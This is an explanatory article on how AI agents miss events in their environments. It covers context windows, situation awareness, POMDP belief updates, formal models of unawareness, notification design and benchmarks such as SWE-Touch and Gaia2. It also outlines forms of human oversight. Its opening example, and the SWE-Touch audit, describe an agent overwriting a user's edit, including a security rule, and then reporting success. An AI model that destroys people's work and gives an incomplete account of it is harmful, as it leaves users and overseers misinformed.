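# What an AI agent can fail to notice in its environment, and what that means for supervising it

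## What it means for an AI system to be aware of an event

An AI agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action and carries it out, with little or no human intervention between steps. The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions can affect or that can affect its task, such as files, machines, other agents and people. An agent can miss events in this environment. Suppose a company sets a coding agent to repair a faulty login page. At 10:00 the agent reads auth.ts, the file that holds the login code. At 10:04 a colleague opens the same file and adds a rule that locks an account after five wrong passwords. At 10:06 the agent saves a repaired version based on the text it read at 10:00, which replaces the whole file and deletes the lockout rule. The tests pass because nobody had written one for the new rule, and the agent reports that login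 works again.

An AI system can be unaware of events even when it is working properly, including a change a person made two minutes earlier to the file it is working on. It is not unusual for people and agents to change the same code. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed a published collection of real coding sessions and found changes by the user in 59.0% of them. An agent could lose the user's work in these sessions, but the figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

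### The agent loop and the context window

A coding agent of this kind consists of a language model, which takes in and produces text, and a harness, the ordinary software that runs the commands the model requests and returns the results. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, follows a session in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. In the first turn, the model requests a test run, and the harness returns output listing three failures. In the second, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. In the third, it requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. The model then replies without making a request, which ends the loop.

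The model computes only when the harness calls it, and its information about its environment comes from the context window, which is the text and other input it can take into account when it produces its next output. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the window in Claude Code holds the conversation so far, file contents, command output and various standing instructions. The copy of auth.ts in the window is text from the second turn, so it stays the same if a colleague changes the file on disk before the third turn. A person at the next desk might see the colleague typing, but the model receives nothing between observations. It can also lose information it once had, because the window is limited in size and Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary when the window is nearly full.

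An agent can still learn of events it did not look for if something puts a text description of them in its context window. Claude Code adds a note when a file that the model has read changes on disk. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes Monitor, a tool that lets the agent watch a log or directory in the background and receive a line of text whenever something happens there. Users also tell the agent about changes themselves. In *Need guidance on how to handle manual changes to files*, a forum thread about the coding tool Cursor, one participant explains that the agent usually does not know about direct edits because they are not part of the chat, so he tells the model to reread the files. Another participant noticed a newer model picking up such changes without being told.

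Whether the lockout rule survives therefore depends a good deal on the harness, and also on the choice of tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Write tool overwrites a file with the full text supplied, without merging, while the Edit tool replaces one exact passage and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. With Edit, the agent could have made its repair and left the colleague's rule in place without knowing the rule was there.

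### Awareness without consciousness

*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) defines awareness by function, as a system's abilities to process, store, retrieve and use information in pursuit of a goal. Many people use "aware" and "conscious" as near synonyms, but under this definition a claim about what an agent noticed is not a claim about its inner life, and the paper leaves open whether any artificial system has experiences. The definition is close to what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness in 1995, which is the availability of a state's content for reasoning, speech and action. Block distinguished this from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to be in a state. The paper's definition requires even less than access consciousness, because it does not require a unified subject to whom the information is available.

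They prefer to treat awareness as a standing capacity, but they also describe a "transient" view, on which awareness is a state that a system is in at a given time. The transient view fits missed events better, because an agent misses an event at a particular time. In the sense that matters for what an agent does, it is aware of an event when information about the event is available to it and guides its actions. The agent in the example could have read auth.ts at any time, but at 10:06 it was unaware of the lockout rule in this sense. Nothing about consciousness follows from whether an agent is aware in this sense.

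Information can be available to an agent without guiding its actions, which meets only half of that definition. For example, a note that auth.ts has changed may be in the context window while the model saves the file exactly as it had planned. An agent can also read the lockout rule, judge that it conflicts with the task and delete it on purpose, in which case it was aware of the edit it destroyed. This does happen. Tan and colleagues planted user edits that conflicted with the task, then audited runs that failed on problems the model had solved when it worked alone. Claude Opus 4.8 had revised or removed the user's edit in 79.3% of these failures. A missing edit is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the agent did not know about it.

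Critics of awareness research on human operators have raised a related worry about circular reasoning. An observer infers from a pilot's wrong response that the pilot had lost awareness, then explains the wrong response by the loss of awareness. The observer can avoid this by establishing what information reached the operator separately from what the operator did. This is comparatively easy with a language-model agent. Claude Code, for example, saves every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, and anyone can search the file for the lockout rule. It is harder to establish how the model interpreted the text in its context window.

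### Three levels of situation awareness

The functional notion of awareness has a long history in aviation and other work where people control complex machines. It is usually called situation awareness there, a term the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1988. An agent can fail at any of its three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, comprehending what that means for the task, and projecting what will happen next.

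In the opening case perception failed, because no observation after 10:04 included the new rule. If the agent had read the file again at 10:05, the rule would have been in its context window, but comprehension would have failed if the agent took the rule for leftover code or did not connect it with the whole-file save it was about to make. Projection can fail even when perception and comprehension succeed. Suppose the agent understands the rule and copies it into its own version, along with a comment that a way to unlock accounts will follow. An agent that projected well would expect the file to change again within minutes and would check it again just before saving. Without that expectation, the agent saves at 10:07 and erases the lines that the colleague wrote at 10:06.

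Making sure that an agent is told about an event need not help it respond well. In the main experiment in *SWE-Touch*, nine coding models worked on repairs to real software. When a model reached the relevant code, the test software tried to change a few lines there in a way that conflicted with the repair, and sent a message attributing the change to the user. This more or less guaranteed that news of the edit reached the model, but the models still solved 7.7 percentage points fewer tasks on average than when they worked alone. Interruption by itself does not seem to be the cause, because small edits in line with the task lowered the average of seven of the models by only 0.1 points. In a comparison of four models, silent edits lowered the share of tasks solved by between 1.0 and 9.5 points, and adding the message helped one model slightly while the other three did slightly worse.

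Those last differences are small, and the planted edits were wrong by design, unlike the colleague's lockout rule. The losses also have more than one possible explanation. In 63.3% of the failures that Tan and colleagues audited, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end, and a model may leave such code in place because it has not grasped the conflict or because it defers to the user. Still, an agent that has received a message about an event has not necessarily understood the event.

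AI safety researchers use "situational awareness" more narrowly, for a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as knowing that it is a language model or whether it is working for a customer or being tested. *AI Awareness* (2025) divides the field into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness, and the safety usage covers parts of at least two of these. Endsley's term is usually "situation awareness", and many writers ignore the difference, but the two terms refer to separate kinds of knowledge. An agent may know exactly what it is and who deployed it and still miss the lockout rule, or it may keep perfect track of the files in front of it and be wrong about its circumstances, as when agents in security tests in 2026 mistook real systems for simulated ones.

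### Four ways of not knowing

"The agent did not know" can describe several different conditions. *SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides useful notation, developed for almost exactly the case of the overwritten file. Let *S* be the true state of the code when the agent acts, and *B* the agent's belief about it. The agent is "out of sync" if any of three conditions holds: it does not know about an update that someone made after it began; *B* differs from *S*; or work that relies on *B* fails to achieve its purpose in *S*. The first two conditions match the first and last rows below. The middle rows concern how the agent interprets its own ignorance, which the notation does not cover.

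| Condition | What it means | In the file example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | No observation has carried the event to the agent | The agent last read auth.ts at 10:00 |
| Uncertainty | The agent considers several possibilities without knowing which holds | The agent puts the chance that someone has changed the file at one in ten |
| Unawareness | The agent does not represent the possibility at all, so it assigns no probability to it | The idea that someone else might edit the file plays no part in the agent's work |
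| False belief | The agent takes something untrue to be true | The agent treats the 10:00 text as the present content of the file |

Missing information is often harmless when the agent is uncertain about it. An agent that gives the change a one in ten chance has a reason to make one more request to read the file, and what it reads will raise or lower that probability. An agent that is unaware of the possibility has no such reason. Being unaware also differs from assigning a probability of zero, because an agent that assigns zero has considered the possibility and dismissed it.

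Missing information does not always produce a false belief, either. If the colleague had deleted the lockout rule at 10:05, the agent would have missed two events, but its belief about the file would have been correct (although it would still be out of sync by the definition in *SyncMind*). The agent can also form a false belief with no information missing, if it reads the whole file but misreads "five wrong passwords" as fifty.

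These distinctions affect what researchers can measure. Guo and colleagues built a collection of 24,332 cases from 21 public software projects by rolling single functions back to earlier versions, and they kept only cases in which the outdated version made a test fail. This is a sensible choice because a benchmark needs an objective mark of success, but it would exclude the opening example, where the agent's information was out of date and every test passed.

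In practice, it is hard to distinguish uncertainty from unawareness in language models. If asked whether somebody might have edited auth.ts since 10:00, the agent will probably answer that this is possible. But the question itself puts the possibility into the context window, so the answer is weak evidence about whether that possibility affected the agent's work before then.

### The forms of oversight

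Oversight is how people check, correct or stop an agent. It takes four main forms, and Claude Code offers a version of each.

A person can approve actions before the agent takes them. In Anthropic's Manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command; in Plan mode, it proposes changes without making them. Recent versions start terminal sessions in Auto mode, where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so another program does much of the approving. Approval only helps if the approver knows something relevant. A manager who hasn't heard about the lockout rule has no more reason than the agent to refuse the save at 10:06.

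A person can also watch the agent live, reading its messages and requests as they appear. This has a similar limitation, since in the opening case nothing on the screen would show the colleague's edit.

A later review depends on what records exist. Claude Code copies each file before the model edits it, so it would have stored the lockout rule moments before the agent erased it. A reviewer who compared the copy with the final file could find the rule and restore it. These copies cover only files, so they cannot be used to undo an agent's changes to a remote database or a live service.

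Finally, people can keep the power to stop the agent. Pressing the escape key in Claude Code cancels the action in progress. If the user types a correction without pressing escape, the agent reads it only after the running tool calls have finished. For unattended runs, Anthropic lets developers cap the number of turns or the money spent, though neither cap is on by default. Either cap ends a run that reaches it, regardless of what the agent has noticed.

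## How an agent keeps track of a world it only partly sees

At 10:06 the coding agent in the opening example was relying on what it had read in auth.ts six minutes earlier. It could not know what the file now contained without reading it again, but it could have estimated how likely it was that the file had changed. The standard mathematical model for such estimates is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which comes from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) presented it to AI researchers with the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it turns, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. Even with a map, it has to work out where it is from what it has done and what it has observed.

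### The belief update

A POMDP describes the environment as a set of possible states, exactly one of which holds at any time. The agent chooses from a set of actions, which can change the state and bring a reward. It receives an observation whose probability depends on the state and the action, but it never observes the state itself. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

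The agent keeps a belief state, *b*, which assigns a probability to every possible state. These probabilities add up to 1. After each action and observation, the agent calculates a new belief state, *b′*:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example of a file |
|---|---|---|
| s, s′ | The state before and after the action | The file is unchanged, or changed, since the agent last read it |
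| a | The action | Waiting for an hour, or running the program |
| o | The observation | An error message, or none |
| b(s), b′(s′) | The probability of a state before and after the update | The chance that the file has changed |
| T(s′ \| s, a) | The chance of moving from s to s′ when the agent does a | The chance that someone edits the file within the hour |
| O(o \| s′, a) | The chance of observing o after doing a and arriving in s′ | The chance of an error message if the file has changed |

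The sum, Σₛ, adds up the probabilities of all the ways the environment could have reached s′ from the old states. This is the agent's prediction before it takes the new observation into account. The factor O then raises the probability of states in which that observation was likely and lowers the probability of the others. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent divides the results by their total to make them add up to 1 again.

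Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal, but the other squares all look alike. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes west, and it stays put if a wall blocks the way. It starts by giving each of the other three squares a probability of one third. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares are 10%, 45% and 45%. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are about 10%, 16% and 74%. The robot can therefore infer that it is probably at the east end of the corridor, even though it has seen only squares that look alike.

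### A file that may have changed

Suppose there is a 5% chance in any hour that somebody edits a certain file, independently of other hours. Just after reading the file, the agent should assign zero probability to its having changed. An hour later, applying the transition probability raises this to 5%. After eight hours without looking, the chance that nobody has edited the file is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so the chance that it has changed is about 34%. (This ignores the possibility that someone restores the old text.) The agent's uncertainty has grown without any new observations because its model allows for edits.

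The agent now runs a program that uses the file and gets an error message. The message appears with probability 0.6 if the file has changed and 0.1 if it hasn't. Multiplying gives 0.337 × 0.6 = 0.202 for "changed" and 0.663 × 0.1 = 0.066 for "unchanged", so the probability that the file has changed rises from 34% to 0.202 / (0.202 + 0.066), or about 75%. If no message had appeared, it would have fallen to about 18%.

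An agent that treats its last reading as current uses a transition probability of 0 where the true one is 0.05. After eight hours it still gives "changed" a probability of 0%. An error message multiplies that zero by 0.6, which leaves it at zero, and no amount of further evidence can raise it as long as the transition probabilities rule out a change. By contrast, an agent that starts with a probability of one in a million passes 50% with the eighth error message, if the messages are independent of one another given the state of the file.

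The belief state also helps determine whether the agent should look again. Kaelbling and colleagues don't distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does some of both. Suppose that rereading the file would always reveal an edit and allow the agent to keep it. Rereading is then worthwhile if the probability of an edit, multiplied by the harm of destroying it, exceeds the burden of rereading. If the probability is zero, rereading is never worthwhile, however great the harm would be. At 34%, it is worthwhile whenever the harm is more than about three times the burden. In the opening example, only six minutes had passed. At the same rate of edits, the probability is about 0.5%, so the harm would have to be more than about 200 times the burden. Losing a security rule probably harms a company far more than 200 readings of one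 file would, so the agent should still have looked.

All of this depends on having the right probabilities, and the 5% in the example is invented. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of how the world behaves. Their methods also need a list of every state the world can be in, which nobody has for a company's software.

### Why unawareness is hard to model

Every calculation above needed a state called "changed". If the agent's list of states leaves it out, the agent can't assign it any probability, and the probabilities of the listed states already add up to 100%. This is unawareness, which Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

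Such an agent is surprisingly hard to describe mathematically. Economists usually represent an event as the set of states in which it happens, and knowledge as an operator, K, where K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that event E has happened. Typically, the agent knows E if E holds in every state it considers possible. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) proved that this framework cannot represent unawareness, given a few properties that unawareness seems bound to have.

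Dekel and colleagues begin with a case that looks like unawareness, adapted from Sherlock Holmes. A dog barks at any human intruder, and a cat howls at any canine one. One night both are silent, and Holmes concludes that nobody broke in. Watson concludes nothing and still considers all three possibilities open: a human intruder, a canine intruder, or none. He does not know that there was a human intruder. He also does not know that he lacks this knowledge, because he has not ruled out the state in which the dog barks and he does know. Standard models of knowledge usually exclude this combination, so several economists had defined unawareness as not knowing something and not knowing that one does not know it, and proposed models that allow both. But when Dekel and colleagues applied the same definition to Watson's own unawareness, they found that he was aware of being unaware of the human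 intruder. They argue that a person may well know that there is something he is unaware of, but cannot know precisely what it is.

Their proof uses three axioms. U(E) stands for the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not".

- Plausibility: an agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event, so K(U(E)) is empty.
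- AU introspection: an agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E, so U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

The proof also uses necessitation, a common assumption about knowledge that the agent always knows whatever is true in every state. Suppose the agent is unaware of an event E. By AU introspection, it is also unaware of U(E), the event that it is unaware of E. By plausibility, it does not know that it does not know U(E). But by KU introspection it never knows U(E), so "the agent does not know U(E)" is true in every state, and by necessitation the agent must know it. This contradiction means that the agent cannot be unaware of any event.

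Giving up necessitation does not make unawareness much easier to model. Dekel and colleagues show that an agent that knows whatever follows from what it knows must know nothing if it is unaware of even one thing. They also try a much weaker assumption, that an agent aware of a statement knows obvious truths about it, such as that the statement implies itself. Even then, an agent that is unaware of one event is unaware of every event.

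Using probabilities does not avoid the problem. Schipper points out that standard probabilistic beliefs also satisfy necessitation. A belief state always assigns probability 1 to the full set of states. A POMDP can therefore describe an agent that is unsure whether a colleague has edited the file, or one that is certain nobody has. To describe an agent that has never considered the matter, a researcher needs to give it a separate, smaller set of states.

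Some later writers dispute how much the theorem rules out. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that the knowledge of an agent with genuine unawareness violates necessitation anyway, so necessitation cannot count against the standard model. He proposes a revised version that allows for unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and finds no reason to think standard models are inadequate for two of them. The disagreement is partly about what "unaware" should mean. But the diagnosis by Dekel and colleagues is persuasive for an agent that leaves a possibility out altogether. A standard model uses the same states for the researcher's description of how the world might be and for the agent's, but an agent that is unaware of something should have a less complete description.

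### Models in which an agent can be unaware

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already found one way to keep these descriptions apart. Their 1985 paper, *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, which they expanded in 1988, proposed a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. The logic keeps a single set of states but attaches to each state a list of the statements the agent is aware of there. The agent implicitly knows a statement if it is true in every state the agent considers possible, and explicitly knows it if it is also on the list. If "someone else has edited auth.ts" is not on the list, the agent does not explicitly know whether such an edit happened. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes that knowledge and awareness depend only on the set of states in which a statement is true, while Fagin and Halpern let awareness depend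 on the statement itself.

Schipper objects that implicit knowledge is hard to interpret. He compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knew the theory of relativity but was not aware of it. Schipper concedes that this criticism is not entirely fair, because Fagin and Halpern were also trying to model agents that fail to draw all the logical consequences of what they know.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, working paper 2004, journal article 2006) uses several sets of states, some with richer vocabularies than others. For two facts from the opening example, whether the tests pass and whether someone else has edited the file, the richest set has four states, one for each combination. One poorer set has only two states, "the tests pass" and "the tests fail", and another has two states that describe only the edit. The poorest set has a single state that describes neither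 fact. Each state in a richer set corresponds to one state in every poorer set, found by deleting the facts that the poorer vocabulary cannot express.

After 10:04 the true state belongs to the richest set, but every state the agent considers possible belongs to the set about tests, where "someone else has edited the file" is neither true nor false. This removes the contradiction in the theorem. "The agent does not know that it is unaware of the edit" is now true only in the states that can describe the edit, not in every state, so necessitation no longer implies that the agent knows it. The axioms on unawareness can then all hold together.

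Their model also covers several people or agents who are unaware of different things. Schipper gives figures for their main example, in which shares in a firm are worth $100 each. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would cost $20 a share, but not of a possible innovation that would add $20. The buyer is aware of the innovation but not the lawsuit. At a price of $100, the buyer believes the shares are worth at least that much and the owner believes they are worth no more, so both may be willing to trade. Classical theorems, by contrast, rule out trade between rational people based on different information alone. The owner can also know that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. Similarly, a developer can know exactly what an agent is unaware of, when the agent cannot.

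### Allowing for the unforeseen

These models help researchers describe an unaware agent, but the agent cannot use them to find out what it has overlooked. It may still suspect that it has overlooked something. Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, give the example of a doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of useful things that he is not, but he could not name any of them. They extended the logic of awareness so that an agent can know there is something it is unaware of without knowing what it is. That logic could not represent an agent that was unsure whether it was aware of everything, so Halpern and Rêgo (2009) changed the models to allow this in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*. According to *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (2009), people can infer from past experience,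 and from the limited awareness they see in others, that there are probably things they are unaware of too.

A designer can build this suspicion into a belief state by adding a catch-all state called "something else" and giving it a small probability. But the update needs the probability of each observation in every state, and nobody has described what happens in this one. Suppose an agent gives "something else" a probability of 2% and gives the other 98% to the file being unchanged, and that an error message has a probability of 0.1 if the file is unchanged. If the designer guesses that the message is equally likely under "something else", seeing it leaves the 2% where it was. A guess of 0.5 raises it to about 9%, and a guess of 1 to about 17%. The result depends heavily on a guess the designer has little basis for making. Even when "something else" is probable, the agent still doesn't know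 what to do about it. Rereading the file would reveal an edit but not an expired password, and often the agent can do little except stop and ask someone.

An agent can also detect surprise by checking how improbable its observations are under its own model. It already computes this probability, which is the total it divides by when it updates its beliefs. If the agent is certain the file is unchanged, it gives three error messages in three independent runs a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The messages cannot change its belief, but a separate program could respond to the low probability by raising an alarm and making the agent reread its files. An agent that had put the chance of an edit at 34% would have given the same messages a probability of about 7%, and would have less reason for alarm because an edit would already explain them.

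Surprise detection produces false alarms, because an agent that makes thousands of observations will see some improbable ones by chance. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but causes the agent to miss more real changes. An alarm also doesn't identify its cause, because a changed file and a faulty error detector might produce identical messages. The more serious limitation is that many events cause no surprising observation. After the agent in the opening example deleted the lockout rule, the tests passed, as it expected. The absence of an observation can be informative, but only to an agent that expected to make that observation.

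### Language models in a changing grid world

A typical agent built on a language model does not carry out the belief update as a separate step, and neither the model nor the harness keeps a list of possible states with a probability for each. The probabilities the model calculates are for the next piece of text. Its internal activity may still represent some of the same information as a belief state, so experiments are needed to find out whether a model acts as if it were updating its beliefs. A developer could ask the model to write down its estimates, or have the harness perform the update, but someone would first have to supply transition and observation probabilities for every kind of event that matters.

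*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models in a game on a square grid. The player has to collect three key fragments and open a door, usually within 200 moves, and sees only the 5×5 area around it. Up to 20% of the cells it sees may be shown incorrectly, and up to 10% of attempted moves fail. The player can spend energy to measure cells that are otherwise hidden, or to see further for one move. Other cells follow rules the player has to discover. One kind yields a key fragment half the time when the player's energy is high, but can turn into a hazard when energy is low.

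The game also changes as it goes on. Hazards spread to neighbouring cells. Every 25 moves the "weather" can change, which affects how reliable actions are and how much energy the player uses. Every 50 moves the game teleports the player to another cell. Every 100 moves the player's own abilities change. For example, it may slip more often or use more energy to look around.

Before each move, the model received the goal, its current view, its energy, keys and score, the available actions, and a short record of recent actions and events. It had to reply with a single action. The prompt contained no map or probabilities carried over from earlier moves, so the model had to infer the rest of the board again each time. Each model played 50 games on each size of grid.

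| Model | 6×6 grid: games won (average moves per win) | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% (35) | 40% (51) | 26% (85) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% (23) | 22% (32) | 30% (42) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% (43) | 28% (37) | 38% (73) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% (31) | 42% (55) | 32% (53) |
| Qwen3 (without extended reasoning) | 2% (110) | 0% | 0% |

No model won more than half of its games at any size, and all did worse on the largest grid than on the smallest. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so most of the gaps between the four stronger models are too small to rank them. Some of the losses may also be due to bad luck. By default the map starts with only two of the three fragments, either in view or still to be found, and the player has to get the third from a rule cell or a hidden cell, where the outcome is random. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka do not compare the models with a player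 that computes the belief update, so it is unclear how many games such a player would have won.

The models gathered information mostly at the start. The four stronger ones measured and scanned in their first few moves, then did so less and less until they had almost stopped. An agent that kept a belief state would become less certain after each change in the weather, much as the agent in the file example did with each hour, and might find it worthwhile to look again. The decline only suggests that the models did not do this, because the player gets its ordinary view with every move without having to measure or scan, and on the smallest grid that view already covers much of the board. GPT-5 mini looked around more than the others early on and needed the fewest moves in the games it won. In a separate test with the other difficulties switched off, it also took more measurements as the share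 of hidden cells rose, from none to an average of 2.6. An agent that weighs the value of information should behave roughly this way.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that some models settle too early on a guess about the hidden rules and fail to recalibrate after shifts. The evidence that they fail to recalibrate is fairly weak. Statistical models fitted to wins and losses linked the settings for teleports and weather changes to losses by GPT-5.2 in particular, but they predicted results correctly only about 60% of the time. In separate tests where teleports were the only difficulty and came every ten moves, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game. That is also weak evidence, because each data point in those tests comes from five games. The study also infers recalibration from what the models did, without measuring what they took the state of the game to be.

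When a model did carry on as before, it had probably been told about the change. The record of recent events included notices of environmental shifts, and the instructions warned that the world might change and that observations might mislead. A model that ignored a shift in the weather had therefore received the information but failed to use it. The instructions did not mention that the player's own abilities might change, so that change would have been a better test of unawareness. But it came at move 100, and the four stronger models won their games in an average of 23 to 85 moves, so most of their wins probably came before it.

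## Which events reach an agent and which do not

An agent can respond to an event only if devices or programs record it and pass the record on in a form the agent can use. When a colleague adds a lockout rule to auth.ts, for example, the operating system records the edit by updating the file's timestamp. The harness then has to pass this on to the model, and if the message reads only "1 file changed", the model could not learn about the rule from it.

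### Looking for events and being told about them

An agent can learn of an event in two ways. It can poll, checking at intervals, for example by rereading a file or opening an inbox. Or another program can push a notice to it without waiting for a request, as Claude Code does when it adds a note about a changed file.

An agent that polls, checking for events only at intervals, often learns of them late. Suppose an agent checks an inbox every 20 steps, and a message arrives at a random moment between two checks. The agent sees it ten steps later on average, and has a 5/20 chance of seeing it within five steps. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, divides a job among helper agents. Suppose the orchestrator can change a helper's instructions only when the helper has finished, and each helper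 works for at least H steps. If a problem arises at a random step, the orchestrator has at most a δ/H chance of responding within δ steps.

Polling can also miss an event completely, because the agent sees only the current state each time it checks. If someone sends a message and deletes it between two checks, the inbox looks the same both times.

Checking more often reduces these problems but has drawbacks. Feng and colleagues took tools away from helpers at random moments and compared ways of alerting the orchestrator, including checks every 5, 10 and 20 steps. More frequent checks led to more recoveries and quicker ones, but cost more. When helpers could report problems without being asked, the system recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. In a broader set of tasks, frequent checks helped when circumstances changed but could interrupt the work enough to lower overall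 success. A missing tool is easy to report, though, because the helper finds out as soon as it tries to use the tool, while a helper that didn't know about the lockout rule would have had nothing to report.

Pushed notices can arrive much sooner, but someone has to decide which events trigger them, and the agent has to know which events those are before it can interpret silence. In the earlier example, there was a 34% chance that somebody had edited a file over eight hours. If the harness reports every edit and has reported none, the agent can lower this to 0%. If the harness reports nine edits in ten, silence lowers the chance to about 5%. If it never reports edits, the chance should stay at 34%. An agent that wrongly assumes it would have heard about an edit will be too confident that the file hasn't changed.

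### Notification filters in Gaia2

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated smartphone where events happen whether or not the agent acts. The phone has twelve apps, including email, chat, a calendar, shopping and cabs, with 101 tools between them. Friends reply, shops cancel orders and other people change appointments, and the clock keeps running while the model generates text. Many tests are less demanding. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) lists nine tests of agents that operate graphical interfaces, including OSWorld and WebArena, that alternate strictly between one observation and one action. Such tests can't show what an agent misses while it is computing.

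Gaia2's agents receive information from the phone only through tool output and notifications. The software adds notifications to the context before each call to the model, and researchers can choose from three ready-made filters for them.

| Level | Events that trigger a notification | Events the agent has to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Messages from the user | Everything else, including new emails |
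| Medium (the default) | The above, plus incoming emails and chat messages, changes to orders, cancelled or completed cab rides, and calendar events that other people add or delete | New products, discount codes, new flats to rent, and updates on the status of a cab |
| High | All events | None |

In one example, a user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother and forward it to the father as soon as it arrives. The agent asks her in the chat app and looks for the answer there, but she replies by email. When a notification about the email arrives, the agent stops searching the chats, reads the email and forwards the password. At the low level, the agent would not have known about the email until it checked the inbox, which it had no particular reason to do.

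A designer who filters notifications therefore decides what the agent can learn without looking, or what it can learn at all if it has no tool for looking. Suppose a user of this phone asks to hear about any new discount code. The default filter leaves out discount codes, so an agent that only waits for notifications could wait indefinitely, while one that opens the shop now and then would find the code.

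Pushing everything to the agent isn't an easy solution either. Each simulated phone holds 400,000 to 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of content, not counting its file system, and the smallest context windows in the tests could have been as short as 128,000 tokens. Irrelevant notices also use up space the agent needs for the task.

### How well agents adapt to events

Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios in seven categories:

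- Execution tasks need a long series of changes in the right order.
- Search tasks need a long series of lookups.
- Ambiguity tasks contain unclear or impossible requests, which the agent should ask about.
- Adaptability tasks include an event that forces a change of plan, such as a friend proposing a different time to view a flat.
- Time tasks have deadlines, such as ordering a cab if nobody has replied within three minutes.
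- Noise tasks add tool errors and irrelevant events, such as spam, to other tasks.
- Agent2Agent tasks replace some apps with agents that the main agent has to message.

A program compares the changes an agent makes with those that human annotators specified, and checks their order and timing. Froger and colleagues tested ten models in 14 configurations, running each scenario three times with notifications at the medium level. The table covers ten of these configurations and gives the percentage of scenarios solved in each. The labels "high", "low" and "minimal" refer to how much reasoning GPT-5 did.

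| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.2 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 20.1 |
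| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 18.2 |
| Grok-4 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 15.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 7.4 |

Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking had the highest score for Adaptability, but its lead over GPT-5 is within the margin of error. Both solved fewer than half of these tasks. An average human annotator could solve every task in the benchmark, though more slowly than the models.

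The Time scores reflect speed more than awareness. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time that models spent generating text, GPT-5 (high) rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore do about a third of the tasks, but was too slow to finish any of them on time.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Feng and colleagues ran newer ones on 128 Gaia2 scenarios from four of the categories. Working alone, Gemini 3 Flash solved 28.1% of the Adaptability tasks and 25.0% of the Time tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 37.5% and 28.1%. When helpers running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash could report problems to an orchestrator, the Adaptability score rose to 46.9%, while the Time score stayed the same. Each figure comes from about 32 scenarios, so one scenario changes a score by about three points. The figures are not directly comparable with the earlier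 ones. Both models are also light versions, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026.

When agents fail these tasks, late or missing events in the simulator are unlikely to be the cause. *SCLATE* (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 Adaptability and Time scenarios, using Gaia2's own software and two versions of a replacement. In all three, every scheduled event occurred, in the right order and within 2.0 seconds of its scheduled time.

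### Events that arrive and go unused

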